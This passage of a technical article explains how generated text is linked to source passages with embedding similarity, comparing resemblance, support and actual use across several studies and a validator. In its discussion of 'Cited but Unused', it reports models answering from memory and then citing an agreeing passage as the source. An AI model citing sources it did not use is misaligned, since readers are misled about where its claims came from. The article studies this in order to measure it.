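# Explaining generated text by matching it to source passages with embedding similarity

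## What it means to match generated text to its sources

Large language models often write from documents included in their prompt. Suppose a model has answered a question about a museum using a press notice, a travel blog and the minutes of a council meeting, and a reader wants to know where one sentence of the answer came from. A common way to find out is to compare that sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, with the embedding of every sentence in the three documents and show the reader the closest matches. The result is a set of links between passages of the answer and passages of the sources.

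Many systems create this situation. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on linking generated text to evidence. Among the approaches that draw on outside documents, 58% fetch the documents before the model writes, 20% use documents supplied by the user, such as a report to summarise, and 18% search for passages to attach after the model has written its text.

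A link between an answer and a source can mean that the two resemble each other, that the source supports the answer, or that the model used the source to write the answer. Similarity scores measure resemblance. How much they reveal about support and use depends on how the scores are produced.

### From text to vector

A segment is a piece of text that a method treats as one unit, such as a token (a word or part of a word), a phrase, a sentence or a paragraph. An embedding model, or encoder, turns a segment into a vector of fixed length. The encoder gives texts with similar meanings vectors that are close together, so the distance between two vectors can be used to estimate how much the texts differ in meaning (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026).

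The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves the cosine at 0.96, because the numerator and denominator both double. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but the arithmetic is the same.

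Training, rather than the formula, determines which texts lie close together. Sentence encoders of this kind go back to *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), which adapted BERT, a language model that had to read two sentences together to compare them. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences that way took about 50 million comparisons and 65 hours. Reimers and Gurevych instead ran each sentence through the network on its own, averaged its token vectors into one, and trained the network so that comparing these vectors would be meaningful. The same search then took about five seconds. They trained on roughly a million sentence pairs, labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. The network had to predict the label from the two vectors and the difference between them. This task trains the network to distinguish the labels,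 but it does not directly require contradicting sentences to have a low cosine.

Reimers and Gurevych also trained on triplets: an anchor sentence *a*, a "positive" *p* that should lie near it and a "negative" *n* that should lie further off. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\max(\|a-p\|-\|a-n\|+1,\;0)$$

and it reaches zero only once the positive is nearer than the negative by at least 1. One set of triplets came from Wikipedia, on the assumption that sentences from the same section of an article belong together. An anchor about a broadcaster named Arnold joining a BBC drama company in 1988 had as its positive a sentence about her gaining media attention in 2012, and as its negative a sentence about her golf. An encoder that learns this well will put the 2012 sentence close to the 1988 one, which is sensible for sorting text by theme and no help to anybody checking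 what happened in 1988.

Newer encoders learn from many more candidates at once. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes three rounds of such contrastive training with a loss known as InfoNCE. For each text *i* with its true partner *p(i)*, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(s_{i,p(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where *s* is the similarity score, *j* runs over the true partner and the wrong candidates, and τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences between scores. Training pushes the partner's score up relative to the rest. In the retrieval round, the wrong candidates include "hard negatives", which the trainers pick from a chosen range of a search ranking.

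An encoder's similarity scores depend heavily on the pairs used to train it, as Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*. They used MPNet, a strong general-purpose encoder, to compare other sentences with "Global warming is real". It scored a sentence calling global warming a hoax at 0.81, higher than the 0.78 it gave a sentence stating that there is no doubt global warming is real. They then trained the encoder further on 248,000 triplets in which a hedged version of a sentence counted as near and a negated version as far. The hoax sentence dropped to 0.39 and the agreeing one rose to 0.85, but the encoder's score on a standard set of retrieval tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8. An encoder that is better at separating a claim from its denial may therefore be worse at finding passages on the right topic.

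### The procedure

With an encoder in hand, matching takes four steps.

1. Cut the generated text and the sources into segments.
2. Embed every segment.
3. Compute a similarity score for every pair of one output segment and one source segment. The scores form a table, the similarity matrix.
4. Apply a rule that keeps some pairs as links and drops the rest. The links that survive are the alignment.

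Each step involves a choice, and the first, the size of the text units to match, is easy to overlook. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% of the studies cite evidence at the level of whole documents, 40% at the level of paragraphs, 12% at the level of sentences and 2% at the level of tokens. A link to a forty-page document may be correct, but the reader still has to search the document for the evidence. Linking single words is more precise, but the same word can appear in many places.

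The rule in the last step matters just as much, because it can change how many sources the reader sees for the same vectors. If an output sentence has the vector (3, 4) and three source sentences have the vectors (4, 3), (0, 5) and (5, 0), the cosines are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60. A rule that keeps the best match for each output sentence returns one link, and would do so even if the best score were 0.10. A rule that keeps every pair at or above a threshold returns two links at 0.75 and none at 0.97.

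Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, give a general form for threshold rules of this kind:

$$\mathcal{A}=\{(z,s) : z\in Z,\; s\in D,\; v(z,s)\ge\alpha\}$$

Here *Z* is the set of output segments, *D* is the set of sources, α is the threshold, and *v* is a function that scores a pair. The notation is useful because it allows any choice of *v*. If *v* is cosine similarity, the links show resemblance. Links from other functions look the same on a screen but mean something else.

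### Resemblance, support and use

Go back to the museum, and suppose the sentence in doubt is "The museum reopened in May 2019." It is false; the museum reopened in September. The three documents contain these lines:

- Press notice: "The museum did not reopen in May 2019."
- Travel blog: "Two years after it shut, the museum let visitors back in on 20 May 2019."
- Council minutes: "Work on the museum building ended in May 2019, and the public returned in September."

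The blogger got the month wrong. The model did not use the blog; it used the minutes and confused the end of the building work with the reopening. Suppose a test has confirmed this, because the model no longer writes "May" when the minutes are removed from the prompt but writes the same sentence as before when the blog is removed.

| Source | Resembles the sentence | Supports it | Model used it |
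|---|---|---|---|
| Press notice | very closely | no, contradicts it | no |
| Travel blog | loosely | yes | no |
| Council minutes | in part | no | yes, by misreading it |

An ordinary encoder would very probably rank the press notice first, since it differs from the output by little more than a "not". The link is useful to readers who follow it, because they will see the contradiction at once. But anyone who sees only a highlighted match and a high score will mistake the notice for the origin of the claim or for proof of it.

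Support is what Worledge and colleagues call corroborative attribution, which means finding sources that back up what the output states. *Citation Failure* (2025) gives the usual test, which is whether one can truthfully say "according to this source" before the statement. To run the test at scale, researchers use an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. A good one would reject the press notice and the minutes and pick the blog, even though the blog is wrong, because a source can support a statement without being correct.

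Use is what Worledge and colleagues call contributive attribution, which looks for the sources that led the model to its output. They define it for training data, by comparing the model with one trained without the source in question. In an appendix, they extend the idea to text in the prompt, by considering what the model would have written without the source. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) built a method on this second version in *ContextCite*. The method removes parts of the prompt and measures the effect on the probability of the response. They note that when a model misreads a fact, a search for support may find nothing, while a test of use finds the passage that the model misread. The museum case is worse, because a search for support finds the blog, which makes the false sentence look well sourced, and misses the line that led to the mistake.

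A better encoder can close only part of the gap between resemblance and support. Truong and colleagues showed that retraining helps with negation, but part of the gap is built into the measure. "Reopened on 20 May 2019" entails "reopened in May 2019", and the reverse does not hold, yet the cosine between two fixed vectors is the same in both directions. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) describe attempts to solve this by representing texts as boxes, where one box can lie inside another. They also warn that an ordinary similarity score mixes several things, including relatedness, paraphrase, relevance and word overlap.

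Measurements also show the difference between resemblance and support. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) took sentences from reference answers and mixed each sentence's own passages with five decoys that shared many of its words. Embedding similarity ranked one of the sentence's own passages first 93% of the time, compared with 59% for an entailment model. The order reversed on short claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. Models trained on entailment or fact-checking reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89, while scores built on word overlap and embeddings stayed around 0.60 to 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a supported claim scores higher than an unsupported one, with 0.5 as chance.

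Embedding similarity can be useful for checking support as well as for finding passages. An entailment model only estimates whether a passage supports the text, and its estimate can be poor. Ding and colleagues tested one that scored 0.90 on a set of short answers but 0.53, barely above chance, on a set of long ones. BERTScore, which matches the embeddings of individual tokens, scored 0.91 on the long answers. Two other trained checkers scored 0.72 and 0.85 on them, so the problem was with that one model and not the whole approach.

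Whether the model used a source is harder still to establish, because the wording of a sentence does not determine what caused it. Two models could write the same sentence about the museum, one from the minutes and one from something it learned in training. A separate encoder that compares the sentence with the sources will give both models identical scores, because the texts are its only input. Support does not depend on the model either. Worledge and colleagues note that the set of corroborating sources stays the same if a different model produces the same output. If a system searches for sources only after the model has finished writing, the passages it finds may support the answer, but retrieving them cannot have caused it.

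Resemblance can still be good evidence that the model used a source. If the answer gives a visitor count of 48,213 and that figure appears only in the council minutes, the model almost certainly took it from there. If the answer states that Paris is the capital of France, a matching passage in the prompt is weak evidence, because the model could have written the sentence without it. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the model would have been to write the sentence without the source, which a similarity score doesn't measure.

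*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) calls a citation that a model attaches to its own answer correct if the passage entails the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced the claim. A correct citation that is not faithful is a post-rationalisation. In the paper's tests, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could be checked, depending on the model, came from memory rather than the documents. Checking whether a passage supports a claim is a poor way to detect this, because a model that answers from memory tends to cite a passage that agrees with what it has already written.

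## Matching a summary to its document, sentence by sentence

This procedure is easiest to apply to summaries. A summary should add nothing to its document, so every sentence should have a source there, and the document is the only text to search.

In *Explaining LLMs for RAG and Summarization*, Klitzke uses about the simplest version that works: he compares a language model's input with its output using a small separate encoder, without probing the language model itself. He chose this approach after others failed. He had been explaining ordinary statistical models with SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, and wanted to do the same for language models, but SHAP could not handle the embedding layers of the newer ones. He then tried two methods from Captum, another explanation library. One repeatedly alters the prompt and records how the output changes, but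 it took too long. The other computes gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, but it ran out of memory on his graphics card.

Klitzke's program splits the summary and the document into sentences and embeds them with an encoder called bge-small-en. Its similarity matrix has one row per summary sentence and one column per document sentence. The program averages each column to give each document sentence a single score, and Klitzke prints the document with its sentences coloured by that score. He also draws a flow diagram in which bands connect document sentences to summary sentences, with wider bands for stronger matches.

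Klitzke tried this on a passage about image segmentation, the task of assigning each pixel of a picture to a class or an object. The colours highlighted the sentences on fully convolutional networks and on two families of methods for separating objects, all of which the summary mentions. In the flow diagram, the summary mostly followed the order of the passage, except for one band that ran from the last sentence of the passage to the first sentence of the summary, which mentions a focus on deep learning. Klitzke concludes that the model took the phrase from the passage's last sentence.

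Perhaps it did, but a model could probably have used the term "deep learning" for a passage about neural networks without reading its last sentence. Klitzke writes elsewhere in the post, "Obviously, we don't explain the model itself", but the diagram's bands look like pipes, which makes this limit easy to forget.

### One matrix, several rankings

Klitzke's text and his code disagree about what happens once the matrix is full. The text lists a softmax step, which converts scores into shares that add up to 1. The code printed in the post has no softmax and averages the raw cosines. A small example shows how much can hang on such a choice. Suppose a museum's annual report contains four sentences:

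1. The museum had 48,213 visitors last year.
2. The museum is looking for donors to pay for building work.
3. Repairs to the roof will cost £2 million.
4. The café opens at nine.

A model turns them into a two-sentence summary: "Last year 48,213 people visited the museum. The museum is asking donors for £2 million to mend its roof." Here is a matrix that an encoder might produce, with invented scores.

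| | Source 1 (visitors) | Source 2 (donors) | Source 3 (roof) | Source 4 (café) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary sentence on visitors | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Summary sentence on the roof | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Column mean | 0.815 | 0.790 | 0.775 | 0.695 |
| Column maximum | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The visitor sentence ranks first whether we average each column or take its maximum. Averaging puts source 2, the donor sentence, above source 3. The donor sentence names the museum, so it scores fairly well even against the summary sentence about visitors, with which it has little else in common. Taking the maximum puts source 3 ahead, 0.81 to 0.80.

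The difference is minor with two summary sentences, but with ten the mean can hide the right answer. Suppose the model copied a document sentence almost word for word, so that it scores 0.95 with one summary sentence and 0.60 with the other nine. Its mean is 0.635. A vague sentence about the document's general theme that scores 0.70 with all ten has a mean of 0.70 and outranks it, although the model took nothing from it. Klitzke suggests using the maximum instead, since one good match may be all that matters. With the maximum, however, a single accidental match can lift a sentence to the top, and a longer summary makes such matches more likely.

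Column scores measure how much the summary as a whole resembles each document sentence. They also don't show which document sentences match a particular claim, which is what a reader usually wants to know. Somebody who doubts the £2 million needs the row for that claim, and the usual rule for rows is top-k, which keeps the *k* highest scores. With *k* = 1, the roof sentence is linked to source 3 but not to source 2, though it combines the two. With *k* = 2, it is linked to both, but the visitor sentence is also wrongly linked to the donors. No fixed *k* suits a summary in which some sentences have one source and others have several.

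Softmax looks like a way out, because it can spread the credit unevenly. For a row of scores *s*, the share of source *j* is

$$p_j=\frac{\exp(s_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k/\tau)}$$

where τ, the temperature, sets how strongly the shares react to small differences. At τ = 1 the visitor row becomes 0.28, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23. Cosines lie within such a narrow range that the exponential barely separates them, and the café's opening hours get nearly as much credit as the visitor count. At τ = 0.05 the same row becomes 0.89, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01. The roof row, at that temperature, gives 0.48 to the cost of the repairs and 0.39 to the donors, which is about right.

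Klitzke finds the flow diagram useful for judging how far the model combined information from different places rather than copying or rephrasing. If a softmax sets the widths of the bands, that impression depends partly on the temperature τ. For the same texts, a diagram of the visitor row would suggest a blend of the whole report at τ = 1 and a near-copy of one sentence at τ = 0.05. Temperature can even change the ranking of the document's sentences. Averaging the shares down the columns puts the donor sentence just above the roof sentence at τ = 1, as the raw mean does, but puts the roof sentence first at τ = 0.05, as the maximum does.

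A worse problem is that softmax always produces a source. Suppose the model invents the sentence "The museum won a national prize", and the four cosines are 0.61, 0.48, 0.44 and 0.40, each 0.30 lower than in the visitor row. Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the shares unchanged, because the numerator and the denominator shrink by the same factor. The invented sentence is therefore linked to the visitor count with a share of 0.89, the same as the sentence that really came from there. Means and maxima at least preserve the drop from 0.91 to 0.61, but using it requires a threshold below which a sentence is said to have no source, and choosing that threshold is a separate problem.

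### Longer segments and joint reading

Some bad matches come from how the text is segmented, and no aggregation rule will fix them. If the report had read "The roof leaks. Repairing it will cost £2 million", the second sentence would not mention a roof, and a summary sentence about the roof would match each sentence weakly. Klitzke's code therefore has an option to compare chunks of three sentences, so that a pronoun and the noun it stands for are more likely to be in the same segment.

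Chunks can be laid end to end or overlap. Ten sentences split end to end into chunks of up to three make four chunks, and a split can separate two sentences that belong together. A three-sentence window that moves one sentence at a time makes eight windows and keeps every neighbouring pair together in at least one window. But adjacent windows share two sentences, so the top three matches may all come from the same passage. With either method, the reader gets a less exact location than with single sentences, and a vector that represents three sentences gives a weaker signal when only one of them matters.

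Klitzke also suggests replacing the encoder with a cross-encoder, which reads both texts as one input and scores the pair, as BERT did before Reimers and Gurevych adapted it. A cross-encoder can relate individual words across the two texts, and Klitzke expects it to be more sensitive to nuance. It is also slower. For a ten-sentence summary of a 300-sentence document, an encoder runs 310 times, while a cross-encoder runs 3,000 times. If the encoder first picks the 20 best candidates for each summary sentence and the cross-encoder ranks only those, the cross-encoder runs 200 times.

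Many cross-encoders, which process both texts together, are trained to score a passage's relevance to a search query. A passage that contradicts a claim is highly relevant to it, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the passage supports the claim. Entailment models also usually process both texts together, but they are trained to detect support, so they might find better sources than a plain encoder does.

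### What the analysts made of the links

Klitzke judged his pictures by eye, on one passage. In *Where did you get that?*, B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) showed the links to analysts, who must know the source of anything they report. The study used newswire from a 2011 summarisation contest, with ten articles on each topic and human-written summaries. Two programs proposed source sentences from the articles for 30 summary sentences. One ranked candidates by the cosine between their embeddings and the summary sentence's, using a large encoder called sentence-t5-xxl. The other used an entailment model, roberta-large-mnli. Three analysts judged the proposals, giving 90 judgements for each program in each round.

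In one round the analysts saw a single proposed sentence with its two neighbours but judged only the proposed sentence, which counted as support if it backed any part of the summary sentence. In another round they saw three proposed sentences and chose between full support, partial support and none. In both rounds they also said separately whether anything in the proposed text refuted the summary.

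The analysts judged the embedding's proposals better than the entailment model's in both rounds. They also seemed to find three sentences more useful than one, but this comparison is rough because the labels changed between rounds and three sentences are more likely than one to include the right match.

An earlier experiment by B and colleagues suggests why the entailment model lost. They had used entailment to score whole summaries, and the score consistently favoured summaries made of copied sentences. When they deleted document sentences one at a time and recomputed the score, only a few deletions mattered for the copied summaries. More deletions mattered for freely worded summaries, because each summary sentence drew on several document sentences. No single source sentence implies the whole of such a summary sentence, so an entailment model gives them all low probabilities. Cosine similarity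 can still be high when a source sentence supports only part of the summary sentence. In the museum example, neither "looking for donors" nor "£2 million" entails the roof sentence, but both score well with it. The comparison was not quite even, though, because the embedding model was also larger.

On refutation the order was reversed.

| Program | Refutation labels, one proposed sentence | Refutation labels, three proposed sentences |
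|---|---|---|
| Sentence embedding | 9 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Entailment model | 0 of 90 | 6 of 90 |

These figures understate how well the embedding performed. In the three-sentence round, 11 of the 15 labels fell on groups that the same analyst had marked as fully supporting the summary. Usually the top-ranked sentence was right and a lower-ranked one described a related event or claim. For example, one summary and its top match both said that the soles of shoes are the ultimate insult in Arab countries, while the lower-ranked sentences said it was throwing a shoe or hitting someone with one. The guidelines encouraged analysts to label such cases, and gave the example of a summary about 17 Chinese nationals caught with 274 turtles, where a third proposed sentence described a different arrest and could count as a refutation.

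The analysts also differed widely in how often they applied the label. In the three-sentence round, one applied it 13 of the 15 times, another twice and the third never. In the single-sentence round, the split was six, three and none.

Many of the labels that do point to a real conflict come from what B and colleagues call time shifts, where articles about one event appear over several days and the facts change in between. Monday's report of a death toll and Wednesday's can share every word except the number, so an encoder places them close together, and a summary written from one gets linked to the other. Similarity works badly for this kind of material because the sentences most likely to mislead are also the most similar to the correct source.

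In other cases, the match was correct but the summary was wrong, and a reader who follows the link can notice the error. One article said that a widow had been married to an alleged gunman for almost ten years, but the summary said she had known him for that long. In another case, a model's summary called one of four alleged masterminds of an attack "the" mastermind.

### Summaries that are easier to trace

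Those two distortions come from a further experiment, in which B and colleagues kept the matching method but changed how the summaries were written. They compared summaries that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote directly from the documents with "hybrid" ones. For a hybrid summary, a program called occams first copies the most important sentences from the documents, and GPT-3.5 then rewrites them as a readable paragraph, with instructions to add nothing. Both kinds of summary shared about the same amount of wording with reference summaries. For each summary sentence, the embedding selected three candidate source sentences. Three annotators judged 30 summary sentences of each kind.

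The hybrids did better on full support in all three collections that B and colleagues tried. For both the newswire and a set of reports on cyber threats, at least 74% of the judgements on hybrid summaries were of full support. The figure was 58.9% (53 of 90) for a collection of tweets, Reddit posts and news excerpts about disasters. Many of the "sentences" in that collection were fragments. Truncated posts produced meaningless proposed sources, so the splitting step had failed before the text reached any encoder.

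| Collection and annotators | Refutation labels, hybrid | Refutation labels, GPT-3.5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Newswire, analysts | 5 of 90 | 12 of 90 |
| Cyber threats, analysts | 7 of 90 | 13 of 90 |
| Cyber threats, security experts | 8 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Disasters, analysts | 8 of 90 | 8 of 90 |

Part of the hybrids' advantage comes from the test itself. For the newswire hybrids, the embedding search covered only the extract, which typically had about five sentences, and proposed three of them. Picking three of five sentences at random would include any given one 60% of the time. For the summaries that GPT-3.5 wrote alone, the search covered ten articles. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the encoder handles hybrid prose better. It does show that narrowing the set of possible sources makes tracing easier, which is useful for anyone designing such a system.

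The hybrid design also provides some evidence of which source text the rewriting model used. The model sees only the extract, so whatever it writes must come from those few sentences or from what it learned in training. Because occams copied the sentences unchanged, their place in the original documents is known.

If 74% of a random sample of 30 sentences have full support, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. Having three people judge each sentence narrows this somewhat, but not as much as tripling the number of sentences would. The drop from 74% on newswire to 59% on disasters could be chance, although the broken fragments make a real drop plausible. The refutation counts are just as uncertain. On the newswire, 3 of the 30 hybrid sentences and 8 of the 30 others received refutation labels. If the two kinds of summary were equally prone to refutation, a gap at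 least that wide would turn up about 18% of the time. The hybrids had higher rates of full support in every collection, which is some evidence of an advantage. I would not put a number on its size, and the study is not precise enough to distinguish a good encoder from a slightly better one.

### Sentences with several sources

Proposing three source sentences handles fused sentences only crudely, because the choice among the three is still a guess. *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this guess by having the model choose its source sentences before it writes. GPT-4o reads a question and numbered source sentences, then writes a short program instead of an answer. Each line of the program produces one sentence by applying an operation such as paraphrase, compression or fusion to source sentences listed by number. For a question about religious education in schools,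 one line fused sentences 6 and 7 to connect religion with the advancement of science. A model then carries out each operation, and the system cites the sentences used as input.

Fusion was common, making up 76.8% of the operations on LFQA, a set of 45 questions with long source documents, and 38.3% on ASQA, a set of 948 factual questions with short Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o chose these operations with fusion as one of its options, so the rates may differ when a model writes unprompted. Still, they suggest that matching each sentence to only one source would often miss another source.

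On both sets, Wan and colleagues compared the programs with a model that writes its answer and citations together. Automatic entailment judges checked whether the cited sentences supported the answer. The programs raised the F1 score for sentence citations from 54.2 to 79.4 on ASQA and from 54.0 to 82.8 on LFQA. F1 combines precision, the share of citations that are right, with recall, which here measures how fully the citations support the statements. The comparison did not use embedding similarity.

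It did play a part in a separate test on LFQA alone. The answers already existed, and people had marked the source sentences that supported each answer sentence. Each method had to recover those exact source sentences. For the program-based method, GPT-4o took the finished answer and wrote a program to recreate it.

| Method | Precision, per sentence | Recall, per sentence | F1, per sentence | F1, whole answer |
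|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Asking a language model for citations | 9.5 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 13.1 |
| Program traces | 53.4 | 37.3 | 47.4 | 46.7 |

An F1 of 0.1 out of 100 is hard to reconcile with the analysts' finding of full support in most of the embedding's proposals. The analysts accepted any sentence that backed the claim, while this test accepts only the sentences that the annotators marked. The LFQA documents average about 9,000 tokens per question and can state the same fact several times, so a method can find good support and still score zero. But a score this low also raises doubts about the baseline, which Wan and colleagues describe only by citing Sentence-BERT, with no rule for how many sentences it keeps. Their table also reports an F1 of 47.4 alongside a precision of 53.4 and a recall of 37.3. The harmonic mean of that precision and recall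 is 43.9, and averaging F1 sentence by sentence can only lower it, so the reported F1 does not fit unless the three numbers cover different sentences. The programs would win by a wide margin anyway, but the size of that margin is less certain than the fact that they win.

Wan and colleagues describe the program traces as contributive attribution, meaning evidence that a source was used. This is largely fair when the program produces the answer. The fusion operation receives only the chosen sentences and an instruction, so the other documents can influence the wording of its output only through that instruction. The model can still add content from its training, and on ASQA the entailment judge classified 9.6% of fusions and 17.2% of paraphrases as not following from their inputs.

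For an answer that already exists, the claim is much weaker, because GPT-4o generates a way somebody could have written the text. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where the Ohio River starts and finishes. The second sentence of the existing answer says that the river runs 981 miles to Cairo, Illinois, where it drains into the Mississippi. The program recreates this sentence from source sentences 3 and 17, although sentence 3 alone contains the length, the endpoint and the Mississippi. Its version also calls the Ohio the Mississippi's largest tributary, which is in sentence 17 but not in the original answer.

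## Choosing the score above which two passages count as a match

Even an invented sentence has a nearest match among the source passages, so a matching program needs a score below which it reports no source. If the program only links sentences to sources, a badly chosen score wastes some of the reader's time. Other programs use the score to delete text, including Guardrails AI's *Provenance Embeddings*, a validator that automatically checks a model's output before anyone reads it.

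The validator cuts the sources and the answer into chunks, embeds them all, and finds the *k* source chunks nearest to each answer chunk. It measures closeness by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, so a smaller distance means a closer match. An answer chunk passes if its distance is below a threshold. The description implies that one close source chunk is enough, in which case only the nearest one matters and a larger *k* changes nothing. If an answer chunk fails, the user can choose whether the program ignores the failure, raises an error, asks the model to try again or removes the text.

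Distances and similarities run in opposite directions, which makes them easy to mix up. Guardrails AI describes the threshold in one place as the "minimum cosine distance" between the two texts, which would pass only the chunks that lie far from every source. A comment in the example code, that a lower threshold is stricter, agrees with the pass rule, so the parameter description is probably a slip. The type of distance matters too. For vectors of length 1, as Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, shows, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance:

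$$1-\cos(a,b)=\tfrac{1}{2}\|a-b\|^2$$

For unit-length embeddings, cosine distance and squared Euclidean distance rank the sources identically, but a pair at a cosine distance of 0.2 has a squared Euclidean distance of 0.4. If a database returns the squared distance and the validator treats it as a cosine distance, the pair wrongly fails a threshold of 0.3.

Guardrails AI's *Adding Provenance guardrails to the workflow* uses that distance threshold of 0.3, which is a cosine similarity of 0.70. Its sources are web advice about cats that avoid their litter box, and the answer it checks has five sentences. The validator removes one that advises putting the box in a good spot away from busy and noisy areas, even though the sources recommend "a quiet, low-traffic spot". One of the sentences it keeps tells the owner to keep the box clean and not to punish the cat or confine her to one room. The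 sources support the advice about cleaning, but they don't mention punishment, and one passage recommends keeping a stray in a small room while it learns. A single vector represents all three pieces of advice, so the supported one may well have raised the similarity enough for the whole sentence to pass.

A second answer claims that cats love lollipops, that they can be retrained to use a litter box, and that owners should reward them with candy. The validator keeps only the sentence about retraining. Guardrails AI explains that the other two were not relevant to the sources, but the sources do address rewards and warn against giving a cat treats for using the box. Removing the candy sentence was correct, but the validator's distance score can't distinguish a sentence that contradicts the sources from one about a different subject.

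The validator's default threshold is a cosine distance of 0.8, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.20. Neither published example uses the default. The example on the validator's page sets the distance to 0.2, a similarity of 0.80, to reject a sentence about Pluto when the sources are about the sun.

### Precision and recall

To see what a threshold does, suppose somebody has checked ten pairs of output and source segments and recorded whether each is a true match.

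| Cosine | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True match? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |

Precision, *P*, is the share of the kept pairs that are true matches. Recall, *R*, is the share of the true matches that the rule keeps. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Threshold | Pairs kept | True matches kept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
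|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.70 | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Lowering the threshold never reduces recall but usually lowers precision. A threshold of 0.75 gives the best F1 in the table, but that depends on one label. If the annotator had marked the pair that scored 0.77 "no", F1 would drop to 0.73 at a threshold of 0.75 and rise to 0.89 at a threshold of 0.80.

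F1 also treats false links and missed links as equally bad, which may not suit the task. In a validator, a false link lets an unsupported sentence through, while a missed link deletes a good one. Suppose a false link carries a penalty of 5 and a missed link a penalty of 1. The 0.90 threshold misses three true matches and makes no false links, for a total penalty of 3. The 0.80 threshold makes one mistake of each kind, for a total of 6, and 0.75 makes two false links, for a total of 10. The 0.90 threshold is then the best choice, even though it has the lowest F1.

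### Tuned and borrowed thresholds

Namuduri, Wu and colleagues (2025) used human labels to choose the thresholds for QUDsim, their measure for detecting texts that follow the same plan even when the content differs. QUDsim links two passages if each answers the questions that the other answers. Six linguistics students marked the sentences that answered each question. Two students handled each case, and a sentence counted only if both chose it. This gave labels for 3,584 pairs of passages.

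For QUDsim and each measure they compared it with, Namuduri and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a random 20% of the data and reported results on the other 80%. If they had used the same data for both, a threshold could have scored well by fitting chance details, such as the label on the 0.77 pair. The threshold for the embedding baseline, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, was 0.71.

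| Kind of text | Precision at 0.71 | Recall at 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| Obituaries | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Creative writing | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Blog posts | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.22 |

The embedding's overall F1 was 0.29. A rival measure based on shared four-word sequences scored 0.22 with a threshold of zero and a recall of 1.00, meaning it linked practically everything. The embedding was therefore only slightly better than not selecting at all. But the labels record shared structure, not shared content or origin, so 0.29 doesn't estimate how well embeddings find sources. The task was also hard. QUDsim itself reached only 0.38, and the passages that two annotators chose for the same question overlapped by 56% on average.

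A threshold of 0.71 found over half of the matches between obituaries of the same person, which share names, dates and achievements. It found one in eleven between stories written from the same prompt, which share much less wording. Even with the same encoder and proper tuning, a single threshold did not suit both kinds of text.

Borrowing a threshold is quicker than labelling pairs. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) borrowed two for *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, a study of which web pages chatbots with a search function cite. They collected 4,200 answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini Flash 2.0 to questions about Japanese and American political parties. For each cited page, they took the highest cosine similarity between any sentence of the answer and any sentence of the page, which gives long pages more chances of a high score. They counted scores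 of 0.9 and above as high, scores from 0.8 up to 0.9 as medium and anything lower as low. The 0.8 came from earlier work on detecting paraphrases and the 0.9 from work on classifying similar sentences.

Mochizuki and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the answer directly reflects the page, and a low score as a sign that the page contributed little. Fixed score bands like these are easy to report and work tolerably for comparing models on the same questions. On the Japanese questions, most of the OpenAI model's citations fell in the low band, while most of Claude's fell in the high band. Both models' answers were in the same language and scored with the same encoder, so the gap probably reflects a difference in the answers. Comparing the two countries is riskier because the answers about Japan were in Japanese and those about America were in English, and a multilingual encoder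 may give equally faithful sentences different scores in the two languages. Checking whether a score of 0.9 means the same thing in both would require labelled pairs in each language.

### Why a cut-off does not transfer

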